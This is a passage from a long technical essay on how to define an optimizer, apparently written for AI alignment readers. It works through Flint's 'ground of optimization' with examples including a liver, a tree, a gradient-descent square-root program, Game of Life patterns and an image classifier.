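In the discussion under Flint's essay, Filan later said it seemed pretty clear that a liver *is* an optimizer, because it performs various tasks fairly reliably and achieves homeostasis (keeping conditions in the body steady). He had only meant to deny that it optimizes income. A liver stores sugar after a meal and releases it between meals, so it resembles a thermostat in this respect. Surgeons can also remove more than half of a healthy liver, and the rest usually grows back to about the original mass. There are therefore good targets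 for applying the robust-convergence definition to a liver in its body, such as a normal level of blood sugar. The internal-search definition still excludes the liver unless it somehow compares options.

### Flint's answer

*The ground of optimization* rejects the question of which part optimizes. Flint treats a person who works for money, together with the whole economy, as one system. The basin of attraction contains the states in which the person is healthy and wants money, and the target set contains those in which their bank balance is high. The whole is an optimizing system because the person can get past many obstacles. The system needs the person's liver, but Flint argues that there may be no answer to whether the liver does the optimizing. On this view, the question is like asking which of a planet and its star does the orbiting, or whether a car's fuel pump is its true "engine of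 locomotion".

The comparisons help Flint less than they seem to. It makes sense to ask whether the Earth or the Sun is orbiting, because the Sun is about 330,000 times as heavy. The point they both circle is only about 450 kilometres from the Sun's centre, so the Earth does nearly all the moving. The question would be pointless for two equally heavy stars circling a point midway between them. A car does have an engine, and a mechanic can explain that the steering wheel controls where the car goes and the fuel pump doesn't.

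Flint had reasons to be wary of dividing systems up. Garrabrant and Demski's work on embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they act on, describes problems with theories that sharply separate an agent from its surroundings. In such a theory, an agent's thinking affects the world only through its official actions, which makes it hard to design an agent that can examine and improve its own thinking. Rohin Shah, who summarized Flint's essay for the *Alignment Newsletter*, considered it an advantage that one could no longer ask what was doing the optimizing. Shah wrote that people who always expect an answer end up with results like the liver that optimizes for money.

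In *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?*, a forum reader asked whether there was an accepted threshold or whether the distinction depended on the observer. Someone replied that this was an open research question, but suggested as a rough answer that a thing is more like an optimizer the more successfully it converges on a target from different starting conditions and despite obstacles. Flint's criterion is similar, but applies to a whole system instead of a thing.

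Filan argued similarly in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. He thought Flint's definition would correctly imply that the Go player with Shin Jinseo behind him is optimizing to win, though perhaps only against a weaker opponent. But if the system includes Shin, it tends towards a win even when somebody removes the player, so the definition counts the whole room as an optimizing system. To credit the player rather than Shin, because the player chose every move, we have to ask which part of the system optimizes, and Flint wanted to drop that question.

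### Finding the part to change

Which part optimizes matters most to people who have to intervene in a system. If an AI system is steering towards a bad outcome, its engineers need to know which component to inspect and which to change. Knowing that the system as a whole converges doesn't help them much.

*Optimizer*, a page of the Dovetail wiki by Altair, takes a position between Filan's and Flint's. It agrees with Flint that optimization doesn't always require a separate optimizer, but proposes a way to look for one. If two states of a system differ only in one region, and only one of them leads to optimization, this is good evidence that the optimization can be attributed to that region. It then makes sense to call the region an optimizer.

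Filan's liver passes this test as an optimizer of his income because, with everything else the same, he goes on earning if it works and dies if it doesn't. A robot's battery would pass in the same way. The page also proposes measuring an optimizer's robustness by how much its surroundings can change before it stops optimizing. This helps distinguish regulating blood from raising income, because a liver can do the first in any compatible body but the second only in the body of someone who works for money.

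Flint's own idea of retargetability gives a better test. A liver has no equivalent of a thermostat's dial. Damage to it can stop a person from earning, but no small change to it will make them work just as hard for something else. A change in the brain can do that, as when someone reads a book, decides that wealth is pointless and puts the same energy into setting up a school.

The same distinction is useful for trained networks. If researchers switch off one part of a maze-solving network and the network can no longer find its way, that shows the part is necessary, as a liver is. If a small change to the part makes the network go just as efficiently to a different place, the part is probably involved in setting the target.

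### A tree without an engine

These tests work best on systems with high duality, Flint's term for how separable the optimizing part is from the part it acts on. For example, a robot moving a vase can fetch the vase if someone pushes it aside, but cutting one wire may disable the robot.

Flint's example of low duality is a tree in a sealed space 100 metres on each side, with fertile soil below and suitable air above. Any state with a viable tree, even a seed in the ground, leads towards a tree that has grown as large as it can. Stripping off leaves, sawing off a branch or moving the soil may change the tree's final shape but won't stop it from growing. Flint adds that a tree cut at the base will sprout a new trunk, which is true of willows and hazels, but most pines would die.

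Natural selection may explain how the first seed came to exist, but it is not a physical part of the sealed space and doesn't drive the growth of this one tree. DNA is a better candidate for the part that optimizes, since it stays the same throughout the tree's life and small changes to it can be disastrous. Flint objects that every cell has its own copy, so damaging a few copies would probably make no difference to the tree. DNA also does nothing without the cell's machinery and the roots and leaves that supply water and energy.

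For the same reason, Flint considers a tree harder to retarget than a robot. To give a grown tree leaves of a different shape, someone would have to change the DNA in all its cells at once. But a tree that grows from a seed starts as a single fertilized cell, and a microscopic change to the DNA at that stage would be copied into all the later cells. So how far a tree has a separate part that sets its target seems to depend on its age.

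### Whether the tree is an agent

Flint concluded that a tree is an optimizing system but not a goal-directed agent. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, disagreed in the comments. He argued that the lack of a separate optimizing part isn't obviously relevant to whether a tree is like an agent. A tree presumably still has to model its surroundings to some extent. Its branches grow towards the light and its roots towards water, and it drops its leaves as though it had predicted the winter.

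He is right that an agent may have no separate engine. A firm run by equal partners who vote on everything can make plans and pursue profit, even though losing any one partner would change little. Wentworth connected the dispute to Garrabrant's open question of whether anything that behaves like an agent must also be built like one. Flint assumes in his classification that it need not be.

Hubinger and colleagues don't count trees as optimizers because plants merely carry out heuristics that evolution selected. This is compatible with Wentworth's examples, because a tree can respond to its surroundings by following fixed rules. When light reaches a shoot from one side, a growth hormone builds up on the shaded side. The cells there lengthen more, and the shoot bends towards the light. This process uses feedback, as a thermostat does, without comparing possible directions of growth.

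Many trees rely heavily on day length to time the loss of their leaves, although the timing looks like a forecast of winter. Trees next to street lamps often keep their leaves later into the autumn, and a lamp should have less effect on a tree that modelled winter itself. On this evidence, the internal-search definition excludes the tree. The robust-convergence definition includes it, and so does the improbability definition, because almost no arrangement of the atoms in soil and air is a tree.

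The shoot also shows that "which part?" can be a good question about a tree if it is narrow enough. In 1880 Charles Darwin and his son Francis reported that grass seedlings stopped bending towards the light when their tips were covered, even though most of the bending took place lower down. The tip detects the light and the tissue below it bends, though Flint is probably right that no single part is responsible for a tree's growth as a whole.

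### Fragile parts and robust AI

Duality suggests that, as a rule of thumb, the optimizer is the fragile part. Wentworth liked this idea at first, then thought of a counterexample. The designers of an AI would want it to keep working if a server failed or some data on a hard drive became corrupted, and ideally even if its source code had minor bugs. Such an AI would not be fragile, but it would still be the part that optimizes the rest of the world.

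Flint agreed that duality is a poor way to tell whether a system contains something like an AI. Most AI systems at the time were highly dualistic, because they ran on reliable computers that their surroundings hardly disturbed. Flint expected that the core of a really robust AI would have to return to a stable configuration after damage, as a tree does, and that tougher hardware alone would not be enough.

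Searching for a single responsible region also fails when a system has this kind of robustness. Suppose three computers run the same program and a robot does whatever at least two of them choose. Corrupting any one computer changes nothing, but corrupting two could disable the robot, so testing one computer at a time would find no optimizer. *Optimizer* warns of cases like this, in which a system survives a change to any one part but not to two or more. An engineer who wanted to retarget the robot would likewise have to give at least two of the computers the new goal.

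## A program that computes a square root

The part that sets the target is easier to find in a short computer program, because anyone can change one value and run the program again. *The ground of optimization* opens with such a program, which computes the square root of 2 by gradient descent.

The program keeps an estimate, x, which starts at 1. Its objective function is (x² − 2)², which is 0 if x² is 2 and positive otherwise, so lower values are better. The slope of this function is 4x(x² − 2). On each pass, the program works out the slope at the current estimate, multiplies it by a step size of 0.001, and subtracts the result from the estimate. It stops when the slope is within 10⁻⁸ of zero.

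At x = 1 the slope is 4 × 1 × (1 − 2) = −4, so the first pass moves the estimate to 1.004, and the second to about 1.008. Close to the root, each pass removes 1.6% of the remaining error, and the program stops after roughly 1,300 passes.

Flint was struck that the program still finds √2 if someone overwrites its estimate while it is running. If a person with a debugger changes the estimate to 3, where the slope is 84, the next estimate is 2.916, and later ones continue down to √2. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone changed one of their main variables mid-run.

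Flint added that the final answer would be identical to the last bit if the program had time to converge fully. When a commenter asked about the last digit, Flint conceded that most numerical algorithms are not quite that stable. The stopping rule also leaves an error of up to 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, so a run that approaches from above stops slightly too high and one from below slightly too low. The target set therefore contains about 5.6 million of the numbers that Python can store, rather than just one.

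### The edges of the basin

According to Flint, the first estimate can be "any number whatsoever", and the basin of attraction contains every number the computer can represent. Neither claim is right. One pass of the program amounts to

new x = x(1.008 − 0.004x²),

and a few starting values are enough to find the edges.

| Starting estimate | After one pass | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Stops at 0 |
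| 1 | 1.004 | √2 |
| −0.1 | −0.101 | −√2 |
| 20 | −11.84 | −√2 |
| 22 | −20.42 | √2 |
| 22.3 | −21.88 | −√2 |
| 22.35 | −22.13 | √2 |
| 30 | −77.76 | Diverges |

If the program starts at 0, it stops at once and returns 0 because the slope there is zero, even though 0 is the worst estimate between the two roots. Small negative starts lead to −√2. This minimizes (x² − 2)², which is 0 at both roots, but it is the wrong answer for someone who wanted the positive root. The program also ends at −√2 if someone overwrites the estimate with −3 halfway through.

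Large starting values overshoot the root. Above about 15.9, the bracket in the formula is negative, so the estimate changes sign. Above about 22.4, where x² is 502, the estimate also grows in magnitude. Starting from 30, it goes to about −78, 1,802 and then about −23 million. On the seventh pass, Python stops with an error because the numbers are too big to store.

*The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) analyses the same formula in rescaled units. Its results place the outer edge of the basin at x² = 2 + 0.5/s, where s is the step size. With a step of 0.1, the program would need only a few dozen passes from a start at 1, but any start beyond about 2.6 would diverge. With a step above 0.125, the roots are no longer stable, and the estimate generally never settles. The program is therefore much more vulnerable to changes in the step size than to changes in the estimate.

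The alternating roots near the edge also fit a more general result. Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, derived the exact region of starting points from which gradient descent converges when it splits a number into two factors. With the number 2, equal starting factors and a step of 0.004, each update is the same as Flint's, and their formula gives the same bound, x² < 502. They also proved that an arbitrarily small change to a starting point on the edge of their region can lead to a very different solution.

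Flint's claim looks worse when we count the numbers a computer can store. Python's usual format covers about 2,000 powers of two, with the same number of values for each, so nearly half of all the values are extremely close to 0 and nearly half are larger than 22.4. If the program starts within about 10⁻⁹ of 0, it stops immediately because the slope there is already below the threshold. Fewer than 1% of the values lead to √2. The narrowing would be 64 bits if all the 64-bit values led to a single one, as Flint describes, but it is about 35 bits with the actual basin and target.

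The program is still an optimizing system, since 35 bits is a lot of narrowing and the estimate recovers from most moderate changes. But somebody has to check the basin of even a program of a few lines, and a general argument can't always replace that check. Gradient descent can diverge even on a convex objective, one shaped like a single bowl, although Flint concludes that it will certainly reach the lowest point in the end. For example, x⁴ is convex, but with a step size of 0.001, gradient descent starting at 30 jumps to −78 and diverges.

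### Solving the problem in one step

Wentworth's biggest objection to Flint's definition was that it needs a path through time. He described a program that takes a convex function, differentiates it symbolically, and solves algebraically for the point where the slope is zero. The program outputs the best value without first improving on a worse one.

For the square root, algebra gives 4x(x² − 2) = 0, so x is 0 or x² is 2. The program rejects 0, where the objective is 4, and returns the positive root. Part of Flint's reply was that the program still has to compute the digits of that root. The formula for a quadratic equation contains a square root, and computers usually find square roots by iteration. Flint argued that practical methods for larger problems also rely mostly on iteration. For example, polynomial equations are usually easier to solve when converted into a matrix problem, which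 an iterative algorithm then solves.

This part of the reply is weak. A program can avoid the loop by halving the logarithm of 2 and taking the exponential of the result, computing both the logarithm and the exponential with a fixed series of arithmetic operations. Standard software solves most ordinary systems of linear equations by Gaussian elimination, the school method of subtracting equations from one another, and swaps rows to keep rounding errors small. This contradicts Flint's other claim, that people solve linear equations iteratively in practice because elimination is too unstable.

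Flint's better argument was about errors. If someone flips a bit during Gaussian elimination, nothing later in the calculation corrects it. Flint expected the singular value decomposition, an iterative way of breaking a matrix into simpler ones, to drive the error back to zero. But iteration alone doesn't correct the error, because the usual algorithms keep transforming a working copy of the matrix. If a bit flips in that copy, they converge on the decomposition of the altered matrix. The square-root program recovers because it returns to the original problem on every pass, when it compares x² with 2.

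Flint accepted that the definition departs from ordinary usage, in which one-step solvers count as optimization. Flint wanted to understand systems that keep driving the world towards a target when something disturbs them. That is a reasonable choice of subject, but it doesn't answer Wentworth's question. Wentworth pointed out that the problem "find the x with the highest score" doesn't mention time, so it would be surprising if solving it required gradual improvement. He also gave the example of a program that tests many options in parallel and picks the best.

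A commenter tried to fit the one-step solver into Flint's definition. The memory cell for the answer could contain any number before the program runs and contains the correct answer afterwards, so the basin is every number and the target is the correct answer. Wentworth replied that the same is true of any deterministic program with an output. The solver would score no higher than the earlier program that sets a variable to zero.

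A loop that keeps recalculating √2 from the logarithm and writing it to memory corrects any change to the stored answer in a single pass, even a change to 0, −3 or 30. Its basin of attraction therefore includes every number, unlike that of gradient descent. But a loop that keeps writing the constant 1.41421356 is just as robust, and nobody would call it a better optimizer than Flint's program.

If someone replaces the 2 with a 3, the gradient program and the logarithm program both move to 1.732, while the constant stays the same. This seems close to what Wentworth meant when he said that his solver, which solves whatever problem someone gives it, was an optimizer in a much stronger sense than a random program. But with its step size of 0.001, the gradient program can settle on the square root only of numbers below 250.

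### A table of stored answers

A third program could store a table of the square roots of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 and print whichever one the user asks for. Its output also changes from 1.414 to 1.732 when the input changes from 2 to 3, so that test doesn't distinguish it from the other two programs. An input of 2.5 does, because the table has no entry for it.

Hubinger and colleagues write that this kind of program, a tabular model that learns the correct output for each input separately, will never be a mesa-optimizer. Any optimization that went into the answers happened before they were stored.

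They also discuss when training would favour stored answers over search. A penalty on running time favours programs whose answers are worked out in advance, while a penalty on program length favours programs that work them out when needed. The table of square roots for the first million whole numbers takes up 8 million bytes, at 8 bytes per root, and returns any of them almost immediately. Flint's program takes a few hundred bytes but needs about 1,300 passes for a single answer. The logarithm program is both short and fast, so a training process that penalizes length need not produce a search.

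A table can also be part of a search. Suppose a program stores the squares of 1.000, 1.001, 1.002 and so on up to 2.000. It can look up the square of 1.414 directly. To find the square root of 2, it can go through the list and keep the number whose square is closest to 2, which is 1.414. Both uses rely on the same stored data, but only the second compares options by how well they meet an objective.

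### What counts as a search

A program that goes through the table of squares clearly meets the internal-search definition, because it lists every option and scores each one against an explicit objective. Flint's program only follows the slope at its current estimate, without listing and scoring options or even comparing two estimates to see which is better.

The definition can't require listing, though, because Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimizers, and most of these use gradient descent, which doesn't list anything. It can't require a loop either, since a programmer could write out 1,300 passes one after another and get the same result. Some researchers think the layers of language models carry out gradient steps in roughly this way.

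Comparing options doesn't distinguish Flint's program from the thermostat either, because the heating term in the room model, 0.9(20 − T), is exactly what gradient descent on 0.45(20 − T)² would give. The distinction between selection and control works better. An estimate of 1.2 on the way to √2 does no harm, but a room at 12 degrees on its way to 18 is cold in the meantime.

The requirement for an explicit objective is harder to apply. Flint's code calculates (x² − 2)² on every pass and stores it in a variable called "objective", but nothing else in the program uses that variable. The program would still find √2 if someone changed the 2 in that line to a 3 or deleted the line. Making the same change in the line that calculates the slope would make the program find √3, so an inspector who relied on the variable's name would examine the wrong line.

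On a strict reading, an objective is explicit only if the program can use it to score an option. Deleting a line that has no effect on its answer would then stop Flint's program from being an optimizer. On a looser reading, an objective is explicit if some identifiable part of the program determines which options it moves towards. Flint's program meets this condition, but the dial of a thermostat and the 2 in the logarithm program would also count as explicit objectives. The looser reading therefore has to rely mostly on the search requirement to exclude systems that aren't optimizers.

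Heron's method, an older way of finding square roots, makes the strict reading look even less attractive. To find √2, it repeatedly replaces an estimate x with the average of x and 2/x. Starting from 1, it gives 1.5, then 1.4167, and after four passes it is correct to 11 decimal places. It reaches √2 from any reasonable positive start, including 30, and corrects changes to its estimate much faster than Flint's program does. It contains no score or slope of a score, only a rule that leaves √2 unchanged. Anyone who counts gradient descent as a search for √2 has little reason to exclude Heron's method, except that its objective is not written down.

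Wentworth's solver, by contrast, has an explicit objective, the function it receives, but doesn't try out possible answers. Calling its algebra a search through all the possible values at once would stretch "search" to cover any correct method, and the definition would then require little more than that the program solve the problem.

Even so, there isn't always a clean break between gradient descent and a direct formula. Calculus Subwiki's *Gradient descent* notes that on a quadratic objective, gradient descent can reach the minimum in one step if its step size matches the second derivative. For (x − 3)², the right step size is ½. From a start at 10 the slope is 14, and 10 − ½ × 14 = 3. For any start, the calculation is

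x − ½ × 2(x − 3) = 3.

The starting value cancels, so a programmer who simplifies the code gets "write 3". The original program evaluates the slope at a possible answer and moves to a better one, while the simplified one has no options and no objective. It seems right that only the original searches, however briefly, and that the programmer did the optimizing for the simplified one. But the two programs have identical outputs, and a training process that rewards speed would select the one that doesn't search.

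Hubinger and colleagues are more cautious about search than their definition suggests. In a footnote, they explain that they ultimately worry about optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search gives a system enough structure to have coherent objectives, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

Simple programs support both doubts. A program that picks a new random objective every second, and searches for the best answer to each, doesn't pursue anything consistently. The logarithm loop keeps restoring √2 without searching.

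### Objectives of subproblems

Finding a search inside a program doesn't reveal what the whole program is for. Wentworth raised this point about Flint's examples. When a program uses a formula that contains a square root, the loop that calculates the root is optimizing, but calculating the root is only a subproblem of the program's task.

Suppose a firm's profit from making x tonnes of a product is 6x − x³. A program finds the best amount algebraically by setting the slope, 6 − 3x², to zero, which gives x² = 2. It then runs Flint's loop to calculate √2, and the firm makes 1.414 tonnes for a profit of about 5.66. The only iterative part of the program minimizes (x² − 2)² rather than maximizing profit.

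The two objectives have the same best amount but rank some other amounts differently. If the firm could make only 0.9 or 1.8 tonnes, 0.9 would be better by the loop's objective, scoring 1.42 against 1.54 (lower is better). But profit would be higher at 1.8 tonnes, 4.97 against 4.67. Someone who mistook the loop's objective for the whole program's would make correct predictions in normal use but wrong ones when the options changed.

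The program's robustness is similarly uneven. If someone overwrites the estimate with 3 while the loop is running, the loop still converges to √2. But if an error in the algebra gives the loop a 3 where there should be a 2, it will find √3 just as reliably, and profit will fall to 5.20. No other part of the program checks whether the loop was given the right number.

Wentworth thought a lot of reasoning might work like this, by breaking a large problem into smaller connected ones and using iterative methods on those. He concluded that even if the optimizers for the subproblems pursued the right objectives, the whole AI might not. If so, someone who found a search inside a trained network would also need to trace where its objective came from and what the rest of the network did with the answer.

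## Stable patterns in the Game of Life

The Game of Life is a toy universe that the mathematician John Conway devised around 1970. Unlike a square-root program, whose author can point to the line that sets its target, it has no labelled parts.

The Game of Life takes place on an endless grid of cells, each live or dead. Each cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals, and all the cells update together, one step at a time. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are live and otherwise dies. A dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its neighbours are live. These are the only rules, and they involve no randomness, so anyone can change one cell, run the board again and see exactly what difference it makes. Enthusiasts have built working computers out of live cells using these rules.

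*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (Krakovna and Kumar, 2021) uses Life to make parts of Flint's definition exact. Krakovna and Kumar chose Life partly because it has no built-in boundary between an agent and its environment. Reinforcement learning usually assumes such a boundary, since the agent receives observations and returns actions through fixed channels. An agent in Life would be made of the same kind of cells as everything around it, and a collision could rearrange it.

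### Placing a pattern on a board

Krakovna and Kumar call any complete arrangement of live and dead cells a pattern. The possible agent is a pattern p with finitely many live cells, and its surroundings are another pattern c, the context. A third pattern, the mask m, marks the squares where p replaces whatever c had there. They call this operation instantiation:

c(p) at a square = p at that square if m marks it, and c at that square otherwise.

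By default, the mask covers the agent's live cells and every cell that touches one. The mask applies only at the start. After that, there is a single board and nothing marks which live cells belong to the agent, which is awkward if the agent moves.

A property P is a set of boards, and a run achieves P if it reaches one of them at some step. The pattern p is robust for P within a set of contexts C if, for every c in C, the run starting from c(p) achieves P. The basin of attraction is the largest C for which this holds.

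Each context passes or fails independently of the others, so the pattern, the mask and the property determine the basin. The analyst can't choose a convenient basin, as the complaint about Flint's bottle cap said was possible there.

Any disturbance, such as an object that will hit the agent fifty steps later, has to be part of the context. A commenter thought this lost nothing, because one can always enlarge the system to include the experimenter. A coauthor replied that some outside interventions probably have no equivalent inside the game. That seems right, because an experimenter could stop a run and type in a board that no earlier board could have led to.

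### The block

The block is a two-by-two square of live cells. Each has three live neighbours and survives, and no dead cell nearby has more than two, so the pattern doesn't change. Krakovna and Kumar compare the block to the bottle cap because the block stays in place but doesn't reliably produce anything beyond its own existence.

A block, which is a two-by-two square of live cells, can repair one kind of damage, the loss of a single cell. The remaining three cells have two live neighbours each, so they survive. The empty corner has three, so the missing cell comes back on the next step.

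An added cell can do much more harm. Below, # is a live cell, and the block starts with an extra cell to the right of its upper row:

```
start    step 1   step 2   step 3   step 4
. . .    . # .    . # .    . # .    . . .
# # #    # . #    # . #    . # .    . . .
# # .    # . #    . . .    . . .    . . .
```

On the first step, the block's two right-hand cells die because each has four live neighbours. Two new cells appear, but after four steps the board is empty.

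Vidunas and Vaicekauskas (2025), in *Conway's game "Life" perturbed*, count 28 single-cell changes that permanently alter a block, all of them additions. Four produce a five-cell pattern called a boat, eight produce a six-cell beehive, and the other 16 leave the board empty. Krakovna and Kumar's default mask excludes the example above, because the extra cell touches the block. But a live cell on any of 16 of the 20 squares in the ring just outside the mask also results in a beehive or an empty board.

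The self-repair still gives the block a small basin. If the rest of the board is empty, there are 16 ways to fill the block's own four squares. Five of them, the full block and the four versions with one cell missing, end as a block, and the rest die out. Five starting patterns lead to one, a narrowing of log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. The block is therefore like the plastic cap that springs back after a squeeze. Krakovna and Kumar are right that the block is not an optimizing system only if the target is not the block's own shape.

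The basin is defined for a fixed property. The minimal property is instead defined for a fixed set of contexts C, as the smallest P for which the pattern is robust within C. Suppose each context contains a different unchanging pattern that doesn't interfere with the block. Every context then leads to a different final board, so P needs as many boards as there are contexts. The block therefore doesn't narrow the set of outcomes, and Flint excluded the bottle cap for the same reason.

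### The glider

A glider is a group of five live cells that reappears after four steps, one square further along a diagonal. Krakovna and Kumar compare it to a satellite, because it can be redirected but won't return to its original path.

Gliders are also easy to destroy. Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* (2024), worked out exactly which surroundings a glider can survive. They studied a window of 78 cells, which has room for a glider and every cell that could affect it on the next step. About 144 quadrillion ways of filling the window have a glider in the middle, and the glider lasts one more step in only about 183 trillion of these, or 0.13%. A glider on an empty board goes on for ever, but the count gives equal weight to every filling, and most fillings are about half full of live cells. The percentage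 therefore makes gliders look more fragile than they usually are.

Beer and colleagues' work comes from artificial life research and doesn't use Krakovna and Kumar's definitions, but it also depends on an analyst's judgment. They treat any disruption of a glider's organization as its end, and they note that the boundary would move if a glider that re-formed immediately counted as a survivor. *Matters of Life and Death in Computational Cell Biology* (2025) reports first steps towards extending the derivation to a wider family of cellular automata (grid worlds like Life).

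A glider can also have an enormous basin without doing anything impressive. According to a commenter on Krakovna and Kumar's post, nothing can spread into empty space faster than a glider travels, so nothing behind it can catch up. If the property is that the glider moves another 1,000 squares along its diagonal, the basin includes every board with a clear path ahead of it, however much chaos there is far enough behind. A large basin is therefore weak evidence of optimization unless the contexts in it would otherwise have prevented the result.

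### The eater

The third pattern has seven live cells:

```
# # . .
# . # .
. . # .
. . # #
```

The pattern eater 1 never changes if left alone. If a glider arrives along the right path, the collision destroys the glider and briefly damages the pattern, which recovers within four steps, according to LifeWiki's *Eater 1*. Patterns that do this are called eaters. Krakovna and Kumar compare eater 1 to the ball in a valley, because many different starting configurations end with it alone on the board. Under the strict rule that Beer and colleagues apply to gliders, it would count as dying each time it destroys a glider.

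Krakovna and Kumar first wrote that an eater can consume any spaceship (a pattern that moves) travelling towards it. After a commenter objected, they narrowed this to gliders and added that even a glider has to be on a particular diagonal. The original claim was too broad, since *Play John Conway's Game of Life* lists two larger spaceships that the eater can consume and an even larger one that it can't. *eater2* describes a bigger eater that can consume gliders on four adjacent lanes, including a glider in a position that would destroy the small eater. The bigger eater takes longer to recover, so it may do worse if gliders come in quick succession.

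Suppose the board contains an eater and either no glider or one glider, at any of 1,023 distances, on a path where the eater will destroy it. All 1,024 starting boards end with the eater alone, a narrowing of 10 bits. If we allow 2,047 distances, the narrowing rises to 11 bits, although the eater is the same. But a distant glider passes through all the nearer positions as it approaches, so these boards are mostly successive moments of a single run.

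The minimal property also does not single out the eater if every context contains a glider. Every run then passes through the board on which the glider is at the closest of its starting distances from the eater. That single board is therefore a property that every run achieves, and it is as small as "the eater alone". Krakovna and Kumar mention a stricter alternative, in which a run must eventually stay within the property, and this leaves only the eater.

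The other two definitions of an optimizer don't help much with these patterns. The internal-search definition excludes all three because none of the patterns compares options. Yudkowsky's measure requires some uncertainty about the starting board. Without it, every outcome has a default probability of 0 or 1, so the score is infinite or zero.

As a counterpart to the ball with a robot, Krakovna and Kumar imagined a mobile eater that looks for other patterns to consume. This would be hard to build, since most patterns fall apart when anything hits them. The commenter who mentioned the speed limit suggested a wall that collapses in the same way wherever a glider strikes it, with machinery inside to rebuild it. A second glider could still get through during the repairs. Vidunas and Vaicekauskas looked for patterns that no single-cell change could eventually turn into an empty board. They started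 from the block, on boards of up to ten cells by ten whose edges wrap around, and found none.

### The empty board

The empty board recovers from every single-cell change. Gardner (1970) introduced the game to the public in *The Game of Life, Part I* and explained that a lone live cell or any pair vanishes on the first step. Krakovna and Kumar originally listed the empty board as an optimizing system for this reason.

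They corrected the post after a commenter asked whether the block was robust in the same way. Every finite pattern has endless empty space around it, and a stray cell far from the pattern dies before it can affect anything. If the empty board is an optimizing system because it absorbs strays, so is every finite pattern. For example, suppose 100 widely separated squares far from a block can each either hold a stray cell or be empty. All 2¹⁰⁰ starting boards turn into the block alone, so the block scores 100 bits without doing anything. This is the padding objection to Flint's definition, with real cells in place of dummy variables.

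One reader was willing to call every finite pattern an optimizing system, but suggested analysing causally independent parts separately. In the reader's example, two planets 20 light-years from Earth are about to collide. The universe as a whole is converging on that collision whatever people on Earth do, so it would be odd to credit them with it. Similarly, a lone cell more than two squares from an eater dies before either can affect the other, so the eater and the space around the cell are separate systems.

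The suggestion works for strays, and running the board without the pattern leads to the same conclusion. The strays vanish with or without the block, but the glider keeps going if the eater is removed. Demski doubted that anyone could write a general procedure for removing an agent from a situation. Removing a pattern is easy in Life, though someone still has to decide which cells to remove.

Two parts of a pattern may be independent only temporarily, however. Some small patterns grow for a long time and emit gliders, which can hit an eater that was at first too far away to be affected. Whether two parts count as independent therefore depends on how long the analyst watches them.

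### The size of a set

Krakovna and Kumar wanted to say that a system seems more like an optimizer if its set of contexts is larger and its target property smaller. They considered several measures of size but found none that was clearly correct. One is the number of boards in the set. Another is the average size of those boards, by live cells or by the smallest rectangle that contains them. A third is the length of the shortest program that describes the set. These can rank the same targets in opposite orders:

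| Target | Boards in the set | Live cells per board | Shortest description |
|---|---|---|---|
| The empty board | 1 | 0 | Short |
| One board with 1,000 live cells placed at random | 1 | 1,000 | Long |
| Every board on which nothing changes | Infinitely many | Any number | Short |

Counting boards seems closest to what Flint meant by a small target, but on an endless grid many of the sets are infinite. Counting within a finite window, as in the calculations above, avoids this, but the answer then depends on the window. One commenter recommended using entropy from statistical physics and treating all boards as equally likely, which would bring back the crowded surroundings that made gliders look fragile. Another proposed measuring a board by the smallest number of live cells that would eventually grow into it, but admitted that this fails for infinite boards.

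Description length is probably better for excluding made-up targets, as in Yudkowsky's test, than for measuring how hard a target is to hit. The third target in the table, for example, is easy to describe but rules out very little. An analyst might reasonably use description length to judge whether a target is worth considering and a different measure for the narrowing.

### Changing the target

The definition of retargetability requires a measure of size too. A pattern p is retargetable for a set of goals if there is a set of contexts C such that, for each goal, some small change to p gives a pattern that is robust for that goal within C. A glider gun, which fires gliders repeatedly, is one example, because rotating it by 90 degrees makes it fire into a different quarter of the board. The rotation is easy to describe but moves most of the gun's cells, so it is small only if size is measured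 by description length.

A Turing machine, a simple computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, is retargetable by every measure considered, because a new input on the tape leads to a new output. A machine that only looks up square roots in a table is also retargetable, so we can't tell from the definition whether a retargetable system does anything that resembles pursuing a goal.

Krakovna and Kumar suspected that retargetability and robustness conflict, because anything that disturbs the machine's input also changes its target. A locked cover over a thermostat's dial can prevent this problem. In Life, the cover would be made of cells that a stray glider could wreck, so the conflict may be more severe there than in the physical world.

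Altair's *Consider using reversible automata for alignment research* (2022), which lists Krakovna and Kumar's post among several alignment projects set in Life, makes a similar but broader complaint. Objects in Life are brittle and often disappear, and two different boards can turn into the same one, so the present doesn't determine the past. Altair recommended grid worlds with reversible rules, where the present does determine the past. The eater depends on Life's loss of information, because the final board contains no trace of when the glider came. Under a reversible rule, when two moving patterns collide, some live cells must eventually leave the area. An eater there would have to give off debris, much as the ball in the valley gives off heat. On a finite board, every run would eventually return to its starting state, so no pattern could keep the whole board in a smaller target set forever.

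## An image classifier and a memory network

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "goldfish". Classifiers don't plan, so they are a simple place to start counting the optimizers inside trained networks. Suppose a classifier has 1,000 labels, all equally common, and its engineers have finished training it and frozen its weights (the parameters that connect its units).

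### The frozen classifier

Random guessing would give the correct label one time in 1,000, so under the improbability definition a correct label scores log₂ 1,000, or about 9.97 bits. If all wrong labels are equally bad, each scores zero. A classifier that labels 90% of pictures correctly therefore averages 8.97 bits per picture. As with the bottle cap, the score depends on the default. If the default is an older classifier that is right 80% of the time, the same correct label scores only 0.32 bits.

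Under the internal-search definition, the classifier isn't an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues use image classifiers as an example of networks that training has optimized but that do not, in general, optimize anything themselves. The network's last layer gives each of the 1,000 labels a score, and a line of code then picks the label with the highest score. Picking the highest looks like a search, but the network only has to produce the scores. The line that picks could be in the network's own program or in the phone app that uses it, and it would be odd if moving that line turned the network into an optimizer.

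*The ground of optimization* lists a similar network that identifies faces as an AI system that is not an optimizing system. Each layer of such a network calculates its values once and passes them on. If someone changes a value halfway through, the later layers use the altered value, and nothing goes back to the picture to correct it.

The classifier reduces a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, which takes up about 1.2 million bits, to a label of about 10 bits. A broken classifier that labels every picture "goldfish" narrows its inputs even more. This narrowing is between an input and an output, so it doesn't show whether the classifier would get back on track after a disturbance.

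### The training run

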